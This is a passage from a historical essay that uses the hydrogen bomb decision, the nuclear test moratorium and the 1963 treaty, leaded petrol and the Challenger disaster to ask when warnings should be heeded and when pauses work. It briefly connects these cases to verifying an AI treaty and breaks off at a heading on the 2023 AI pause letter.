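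The majority's case was weakest in its hope that the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for this hope. But the majority's point about retaliation does not depend on it. If atomic bombs were enough to deter the Soviets from using a Super, the United States could safely hold back even if the Soviet Union did not.

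### The case for building it

In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, AEC chairman David Lilienthal (1949) told Truman that the commissioners had split three to two against the project. The minority, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about international controls and to build the bomb if that failed.

Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. This is close to the argument for waiting that Arrow and Fisher worked out 25 years later. The argument holds only if starting late would not do too much harm, and the commissioners believed that matching a determined Soviet effort "would require vigorous action now".

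Two weeks later, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) gave his own reasons and no longer asked for secret talks first. He thought the country had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds, or that the Kremlin would believe an American promise to do so. Replying to Smyth, he argued that if the United States renounced the bomb and later changed its mind during a crisis, the reversal could look like a statement of hostile intent.

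Strauss also corrected one of the more alarming warnings. The commission had told Truman that perhaps ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, but new studies put the number at many hundreds. The correction did not affect the moral objection to destroying whole cities, but it meant that Truman's advisers had given him a frightening figure before anyone had calculated it properly.

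The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. They argued that American renunciation would not stop anyone else from building it and that the military considerations decisively outweighed the moral ones. They wanted to find out whether the bomb could work, but did not ask for a crash programme.

Edward Teller, a physicist who had been working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, lobbied for it in Washington. Herbert York wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that its advocates feared a Soviet monopoly would make the United States a second-class power or even force it to surrender. Teller also thought that giving moral advice was not a scientist's job. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1950, he argued that scientists should find out what was possible and let the American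 people and their representatives decide whether to build the bomb. The public had had little chance to decide, because the government had kept almost the whole debate secret.

### Truman's decision

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, they recommended that he proceed. In Bundy's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. All three nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

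Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter the same day, he directed Lilienthal to determine whether the bomb was technically feasible, which formally left the decision about making and stockpiling bombs for later. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy paper Truman commissioned that day, quotes an adviser's question about whether such a programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". In practice the programme did prejudge them, because only a test could settle feasibility and few people expected a president to shelve a weapon that had just worked. In March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

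Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the bomb or renouncing it unilaterally, but objected that nobody had developed a third, the Fermi–Rabi pledge. The main text of the AEC's memorandum included only one sentence on the pledge, and Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Secrecy contributed to the neglect. The advisers who understood test detection best had agreed not to lobby, while the bomb's supporters lobbied hard. Truman also wanted to decide before public debate could force his decision.

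### The proposal of 1952

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel. This removed much of the technical doubt, and the AEC scheduled a full-scale test in the Pacific for 1 November 1952.

That spring Acheson appointed a panel on disarmament, again with Oppenheimer as chairman. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. Bundy became its secretary, so he took part in the events he later wrote about. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Bush suggesting in May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. Each side could check on the other without sending inspectors. Bush meant this only as an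 illustration, but the panel developed it into a proposal to postpone the November test and seek a ban.

The panel argued that the first test would be a point of no return. A success would prove the bomb could work and push the Soviets to hurry, and its fallout might help them guess the design. If both sides acquired the weapon, the United States and its allies would have more to lose because they had more large cities. The American lead in atomic bombs was also big enough to make some delay safe. Bush added that a president about to leave office should not commit his successor to a more dangerous world.

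John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that a ban without inspectors would undercut the American position that every disarmament agreement needed them. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, thought the Soviets would use a ban to catch up in secret and then break it by testing. He also doubted that monitoring from a distance would always be good enough, and he hoped an American lead might frighten the Soviets into a disarmament agreement.

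By this time the panel had few allies. Some of the bomb's opponents had left government, and others had changed their minds once there was a workable design. American troops were also fighting communist armies in Korea. Acheson and the new Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead on schedule, days before the presidential election.

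### Would waiting have cost much?

In the table, a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a force of about 15 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Approximate force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet Union | First Soviet atomic bomb | 22 kilotons |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first full-scale hydrogen explosion, from a device of about 80 tons that no aircraft could carry | 10 megatons |
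| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | First Soviet bomb with some fusion fuel, of a design with limited power | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", with solid fuel suitable for a usable weapon | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet bomb comparable in design to Mike, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

Strauss thought Truman had acted just in time, since the Soviet test of August 1953 came only nine months after Mike. York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, disagreed. The Soviet bomb was far less powerful than Mike, and its design could not be scaled up in the same way. York concluded that the United States could have waited until that test to start work and still built its own bomb in time to match the Soviets.

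The dates roughly support York's view. The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to Mike. If they had started in August 1953 and worked at the same speed, they would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviets first tested a bomb of the same kind. During that time, they would have had about ten times as many atomic bombs as the Soviet Union. York also thought that the Soviets would have taken longer without Mike, which showed them that a much better design existed. He suspected that they also learned something from its fallout, but later evidence suggests that their instruments were not good enough.

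York wrote with hindsight, knowing what the Soviets had achieved. In 1949 Strauss feared that a Soviet project might already be "well along to completion", and nobody in Washington could rule that out. The majority of the scientific advisers erred in the other direction. They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have the weapon within ten years, but the Soviets had it in six. Bundy accepted York's technical case but disagreed about the politics. He thought any president who had held back would have suffered terribly when news of a Soviet test arrived.

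The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on in either case. Sakharov's group had been working on the weapon since 1948, well before Truman's decision. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also thought it unlikely that the Soviets would have welcomed a test ban.

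York and Sakharov could both be right. In that case, waiting would have carried little risk but would probably have delayed the bomb by no more than a few years. This counts against the majority's unconditional promise more than against the Fermi–Rabi pledge. If Stalin had refused to join the pledge, the United States could have gone ahead. If he had joined and cheated, a test would have exposed him, and on York's figures the United States could have safely waited until then to start. The pledge might well have failed, but proposing it would have risked little. By 1952, the government had a working design and a test date, which made the same offer much harder to make.

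### How the test moratorium began

The Bravo test of 1954 was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. People had worried about fallout beforehand. But according to Merril Eisenbud, who directed the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) health and safety laboratory, an influential group of officers and civilians insisted that the earlier Mike test had produced no fallout (National Security Archive, 2024). When the AEC recommended having the means to evacuate people, the military refused because it expected no fallout. The accident helped start a worldwide movement against testing.

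In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to police a ban. They agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land, plus some on ships, could detect explosions as small as five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent treaty would begin. Britain made the same offer.

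All three countries knew the date in advance and hurried to test before it. The United States conducted 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks. The Soviets, who had resumed testing in September, set off two more bombs in the first days of the talks and then stopped. The three countries conducted about twice as many tests in 1958 as in 1957.

The halt that followed rested on separate promises by each government rather than a treaty, with no inspectors and no agreed procedure for ending it. American officials could not agree on whether it helped them, and an Ad Hoc Working Group (1958) with members from the White House, the Pentagon, the AEC and the CIA reached no conclusion about the net military effect of stopping.

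### The argument over underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the air leaves detectable debris, but the only detectable sign of an underground one may be a tremor, which can look much like a small earthquake.

When the scientists met in Geneva, they had data from only one fully contained underground explosion. The American tests that October produced weaker tremors than the scientists had expected. Many more earthquakes would therefore resemble a five-kiloton bomb, and American officials now thought the proposed network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of reopening a settled question to avoid a treaty.

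The next year Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, calculated that a country could cheat by muffling a test in a huge underground cavity. In theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. Digging a large enough cavity would be a vast project and hard to hide, but opponents of a ban could now point to a method of evasion that nobody could rule out.

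The Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and at one stage asked for about twenty visits a year. The Soviets regarded inspectors as spies and offered three. Some people opposed a ban mainly because they wanted new weapons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing so that the laboratories could develop small battlefield weapons. The dispute over detection suited these opponents, but detection was also a real scientific problem.

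### The Soviet resumption of September 1961

The promises to stop testing weakened well before anyone broke them. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by its promise, although it would give notice before testing. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had said that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow later used the French tests to justify resuming its own.

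American officials also considered restarting tests. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists a memorandum to the AEC's chairman that recommended resuming them underground. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 experiments that used real bomb materials but released so little nuclear energy that the government did not count them as tests.

In the spring of 1961 Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, judged in *Memorandum on Possible Courses of Action Relating to Negotiations with the Soviets* that the Soviets were stalling, and he expected them to drag out the talks without breaking them off. In July Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans and endanger the negotiations. At dinner Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests and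 told him to leave politics to the politicians.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including one of 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. Preparing so many tests must have taken months, during which Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a moratorium because the Soviets could use it to catch up in theoretical work, then break it and test what they had designed.

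Western instruments detected the new explosions at once, as intended, but they could not detect people designing bombs, assembling them or preparing a test site. A ban on testing alone allowed all of that, so a government could prepare to resume testing while still keeping its promise.

The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not begin an atmospheric series until April 1962. The Ad Hoc Working Group had predicted in 1958 that the harm to the laboratories would depend on how long a halt lasted and whether the staff thought it permanent. In March 1962 Kennedy said that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected pausing while staying ready to restart, arguing that good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen. Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the AEC, had already opposed another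 "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*.

The Soviets seem to have gained something, though not a decisive lead. By July 1963, the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) put them ahead in explosive power for a given weight among the very largest bombs. The two countries were about equal between two and ten megatons, and the Americans were slightly ahead towards the lower end of that range.

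### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both governments were keener to agree, but they still could not settle how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors because each country could detect the others' tests from outside their territory, the method Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949. Checks on an AI treaty are harder to design, partly because data centres give off no fallout.

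Kennedy won the military's support for the treaty by promising to continue underground tests, maintain the laboratories and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted weapon designers to keep working on very large bombs so that they could move quickly if a president decided to restart those tests. The United States thus prepared openly for the treaty to fail, despite Kennedy's doubts the year before, and could keep its scientists busy with underground tests.

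The three countries kept their tests out of the atmosphere for the rest of the Cold War, and fallout dropped sharply. The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. The United States carried out more tests after signing it than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

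## Warnings overruled: leaded petrol and the Challenger launch

American companies stopped selling leaded petrol in May 1925 because it might be poisoning the public. They started again the next year, after a short study had found no clear harm, and some motorists were still using it until 2021. In January 1986, managers at NASA and one of its suppliers overruled engineers who wanted to postpone the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing its seven astronauts. Both warnings were right, and it is fairly clear why people dismissed them, but it is much harder to say how often warnings like these are right.

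### The deaths of 1924 and the suspension of sales

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol cured "knock", a combustion fault that limited engine power. Doctors had long known that lead is a poison that builds up in the body. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that in October 1922, four months before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and because ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, wrote to the chemical company DuPont instead. Thomas Midgley, who had led GM's research, replied that the companies had considered the question seriously, although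 "no actual experimental data has been taken".

In late October 1924 the additive poisoned workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey. Of the 49 people who worked there, five died within days and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Workers had already died at two other plants. At a press conference Midgley poured the additive over his hands to persuade reporters that it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned sales of the fuel.

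The dead men had handled the concentrated additive, and the companies argued that petrol containing a trace of it was a different matter. They had a point, since nobody had yet reported a poisoned motorist. But Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and leading authority on lead in industry, worried that exhaust would spread lead through every city and that people would absorb a little of it every day for years. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. Hamilton said that an employer might control conditions in a factory, but asked "how are you going to control the whole country?" She pointed out that even strictly supervised lead factories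 still had cases of poisoning.

The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. The Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington on 20 May. He had no legal power to ban the fuel, though Henderson noted that the government would have had ample power over a food. After one day of argument, the conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven experts to report by January if possible.

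### A study of 252 people

The committee arranged for medical examinations of 252 people in Ohio:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Workers at two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

*ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that the doctors found some damaged red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning in people who worked with the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban if proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. Sales resumed that year.

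This study had little chance of detecting the harm that Henderson and Hamilton feared. It included no children, who later proved the most vulnerable, and nobody in it had used the fuel for much more than two years. The groups were also small. If leaded petrol had already made 1% of the workers exposed to it ill, there would still have been about a 26% chance of finding no case among the 134 in the study.

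Committee members knew most of this. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) wrote that their deadline had limited them to studying few people for a short time. They warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and wanted Congress to pay for it.

A longer halt to sales would not have solved the problem by itself, because a product's slow harms cannot appear while nobody is using it. The committee's plan to keep examining people as use of the fuel grew would probably have worked better, especially if the government had first limited sales to a few cities. But the Public Health Service left further studies to the companies, and leaded petrol spread across the country without independent monitoring.

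A longer pause could have given other fuels a chance. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to prevent engine knock, but Kovarik found that he and his colleagues had studied several others. Petrol with 10–20% alcohol worked equally well, and Standard Oil itself sold a blend with benzene. Lead's main advantage was that a penny's worth would treat a gallon. GM expected to make three cents a gallon from it. Giving it up would therefore have cost the companies a lot of money and motorists a smaller amount, but contrary to what Ethyl's representatives suggested, it would hardly have stopped the car industry's progress.

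### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a physician GM had hired in 1924, told the Washington conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that "an actual hazard exists", but that they would not give up such a useful product because of an opinion. A hospital doctor who had treated the Bayway workers proposed instead that the fuel stay off the market until someone conclusively showed it was safe.

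Kehoe's rule sounds reasonable, and people apply something like it to most everyday products. Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the companies were right to sell the fuel if it was harmless, but if it was a slow poison, the rule let them keep selling it until the harm was proved, while the public bore the damage.

The proof took especially long because the industry paid for nearly all the research. Before the conference, GM had funded government animal experiments under contracts that came to require Ethyl's approval before publication. After 1926 the lead industry built a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, paid all but one dollar of his annual salary and financed most of his work. By his own account, his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels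 of lead. Some other experts whom Ethyl paid kept their doubts private. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for the company, wrote in a confidential letter in May 1925 that he was "convinced that there is some hazard".

Kehoe's central scientific claim was that everyone naturally has lead in the body and can cope with it below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. His evidence was that he found lead even in people who did not work with it. But his first comparison group worked at the GM plant in Dayton, where the additive was made, and his second, in a Mexican village, ate from dishes that contained lead. Henderson had noticed a similar problem in 1925, when Kehoe reported that lead had got into the control animals in one of his experiments.

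### How Patterson and Needleman overturned it

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the mistake while using lead to determine the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept spoiling his measurements, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. There he could measure lead in ancient ice, deep-sea fish and people who had died before the Iron Age. According to Caltech, he estimated in 1965 that Americans carried up to 100 times more lead than their preindustrial ancestors. The levels that Kehoe called normal were typical of modern people but far above natural levels.

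*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes the reaction to Patterson's paper. Kehoe reviewed it for a journal and recommended publishing it because he thought it so wrong that others should refute it in public. Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry. At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe testified that leaded petrol posed no present hazard and that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive".

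Patterson had shown that people carried unnatural amounts of lead, but not that these amounts made them ill. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, provided much of the evidence that they did. In 1979 he and his colleagues published a study of schoolchildren near Boston, whose exposure they measured from baby teeth, which store lead. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. Those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after the researchers allowed for differences in family background. Teachers also rated them as more distractible. Later studies have found damage at blood lead levels of five micrograms per decilitre and below. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee report that there seems to be no safe threshold for a child's developing brain.

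By then, the US government had begun to abandon Kehoe's rule. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol in 1972, before Needleman's study. They believed the law did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm", according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. A federal appeals court agreed in 1976 that a significant risk was enough. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s to reduce other pollution, so much of the decline in leaded petrol would probably have happened without any warning about lead. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following that decline.

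Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Estimates of the total harm are rough, because people also took in lead from paint and pipes. The Nation (2000) put the number of young American children with toxic exposure to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987 at about 68 million. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The United Nations Environment Programme expected the worldwide end of sales to prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

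### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's two booster rockets, had one evening to argue against launching Challenger, whereas the danger from leaded petrol took decades to establish. The company built the rockets in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to close a gap. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew.

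On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol and NASA discussed the next morning's launch in a three-hour telephone conference, according to a University of Waterloo teaching text. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, when a lot of hot gas had leaked past the first ring. NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, which made it doubtful that cold was the cause.

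Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer in private. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that one of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended the launch without their engineers' agreement.

Before an ordinary launch, Thiokol had to satisfy NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. Lund later testified that this time he felt he had to prove that they were not. The engineers could not, because nobody had enough data on how the joints behaved near freezing. Under the usual burden of proof, that lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

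The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the advice not to launch below 53°F or the engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand another contractor's warning about ice on the launch pad. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

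### The flights missing from the chart

Anyone can check the argument about temperature, because technicians had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights. They had found heat damage to the rings, or leaks past them, on seven. But that evening's discussion of temperature dealt only with flights that had problems, and a chart of those seven shows no clear trend. The pattern appears when the other 16 are included:

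| Temperature of the joints | Flights with ring problems | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or warmer | 3 | 16 |

The middle and last columns together show that problems occurred on all four cold flights but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems would be about one in 250. From the middle column alone, problems appear about as common in warm weather as in cold.

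The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a complete chart could have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that this was unfair to the engineers, who had only hours to prepare and did not have the temperatures for all the earlier flights. Their defence seems reasonable, but it also shows how poorly both organisations had prepared for a question Boisjoly had been raising for months.

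The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used the 23 flights to estimate how the chance of ring damage varied with temperature, and then estimated how often such damage would lead to disaster, which required gas to get past both the first ring and the backup. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at about 13% at 31°F, the estimated temperature of the joints at launch, and about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure could be well off, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F and they had to extend the trend by 22 degrees.

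If the 13% estimate is taken at face value, the launch was likely to succeed, and success would have made the engineers' warning look like a false alarm. The warning would still have been a good one, because waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. By the decision rule given earlier, waiting was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay, which hardly anyone would deny.

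### How damage came to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines why competent people kept launching shuttles with damaged seals. She traces the problem to the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded one of the sealing rings. The design did not allow for any gas reaching them. Engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and recommended flying again. When erosion recurred, it was within the range they had already accepted. In April 1985 gas burned through a first ring and reached the backup, and the engineers revised their analysis to accept that too.

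Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from what they expected, and it becomes the standard by which they judge the next one. In her account, NASA's managers followed the agency's rules. She rejects the popular story that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The rules required numerical evidence, and the engineers had little that evening. Boisjoly and his colleagues had also endorsed earlier flights despite the damage, so their sudden objection looked inconsistent.

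Her account is more worrying than the popular one, because replacing a few reckless managers would not solve the problem. It also explains why a run of successes was so misleading. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. A spacecraft with a 5% chance of disaster on every flight would survive that many flights about 29% of the time. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while some engineers put it closer to one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

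After the Challenger accident, Boisjoly complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had rethought its approach enough. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports his complaint. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster before a piece fatally damaged Columbia.

### The record of missed and false alarms

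Leaded petrol and Challenger are famous because the warnings came true, so they cannot show how often warnings come true. The largest collection of such cases, *Late lessons from early warnings*, has the same limitation. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published the first volume in 2001, with 14 case studies. Credible warnings about radiation dated from 1896 and about asbestos from 1898, yet the EU's full ban on asbestos took effect only in 2005. The agency plausibly attributes such delays to the fact that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is harder to attribute.

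The obvious objection is that the editors picked hazards they already knew to be real. Anyone who searches backwards from disasters will usually find somebody who gave a warning, but will never find the warnings that no disaster followed. In the first section's example, with 80 true warnings and 990 false alarms, this method would find only true warnings.

The agency tried to answer the objection in its second volume, published in 2013. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless. They found 88 and judged only four to be false alarms. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, such as acid rain, which did damage some sensitive forests. In another third, the evidence was still too uncertain to tell. In most of the rest, governments had never regulated the supposed danger, the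 critics had considered only some of the risks, or the precaution had created a risk of its own.

The four that remained were all American:

- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest again. The disease returned but did far less damage.
- In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
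- From 1977 products with the sweetener saccharin had to carry a cancer warning, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that this did not apply to people.
- Regulators were slow to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food, even after research had shown that the food was safe to eat.

The swine flu case was the most harmful. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford's advisers unanimously supported mass vaccination. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because a rare nerve disease was several times more common among the vaccinated. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible at the time, since a pandemic might have killed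 millions. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, and his committee never properly discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have guarded against much of the danger without exposing anyone to side effects, although officials feared that distributing it later would take too long.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms, but finding only four in 88 cases is weaker support for this than it sounds. The 88 cases are not a sample of all warnings, and the definition of a false alarm is strict. A case counts only if a government acted and scientists are now highly confident that the danger was not real. This excludes the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. No government restricted the vaccine, but the claim frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children.

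The undecided cases matter even more, because the number of false alarms could rise from four to more than 30 if all of them turned out to be harmless. Mobile phones were one of these cases. The European Environment Agency had itself warned early on that they might cause head cancers, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between the phones and brain cancer.

### Counting warnings before the outcome is known

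A fair count would have to start with the warnings and record what followed each one, as weather forecasters routinely do. About seven in ten tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and most people would still rather have the warnings, because taking shelter takes little effort. But the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped paying attention.

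Nobody keeps such a record for warnings of technological or social catastrophe, but some of the best-known ones were badly wrong. In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock predicted mass famine by 1975. They advised the United States to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India and Egypt. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. There were serious famines in that decade, but none on this scale, and Indian harvests grew quickly as farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice. If American officials had followed the Paddocks' advice, they might have caused the deaths the brothers predicted.

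Other warnings are hard to judge even afterwards. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people take this as proof that the repairs worked. Others point out that countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Both are probably partly right. The fault was real and programmers had found it in many systems, but much of the spending may have been unnecessary.

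### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Since the overall record is so unclear, it may be more useful to ask which warnings deserve attention. Richard Clarke, who had warned the White House about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, another former national security official, took this up in *Warnings* (2017). They studied seven disasters that somebody had predicted, including the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011. From these they drew up a list of things to look for:

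- **The warning:** Could anyone do something about the danger? Are people rejecting the warning only because nothing like it has happened before, or because it sounds outlandish?
- **The person giving it:** Does this person have proven expertise in the subject, rely on data, question accepted views and feel personally responsible for speaking out?
- **The people who must act:** Do they understand the subject well enough to judge, and is it clearly anyone's job to respond?
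- **The critics:** Do they have money or reputations at stake? Are they answering the evidence, or only objecting that the person is an outsider or that it is too early to act?

Henderson and Hamilton do very well on this list. They were experts on poisons, evidence from other forms of lead poisoning supported their case, and their main opponents stood to make a fortune. Boisjoly does well too, except that he had less data than he needed.

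However, Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria from people who had been right, without checking how many mistaken people would also have met them. Ehrlich would have met quite a few. He was a respected scientist who used plenty of figures, felt a strong duty to speak out and described a danger that governments could act on. He does worse on expertise, since he specialised in butterflies and the question was how much food farmers could grow. Several of the other criteria mainly help explain why people ignore a warning, rather than show whether it is true. The most useful ones are probably whether the person knows the particular subject and whether the critics have an answer to the evidence.

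Clarke and Eddy also named living people whose warnings they thought deserved a hearing. One was the journalist Laurie Garrett, who said less than three years before COVID-19 that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. Another was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s.

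## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

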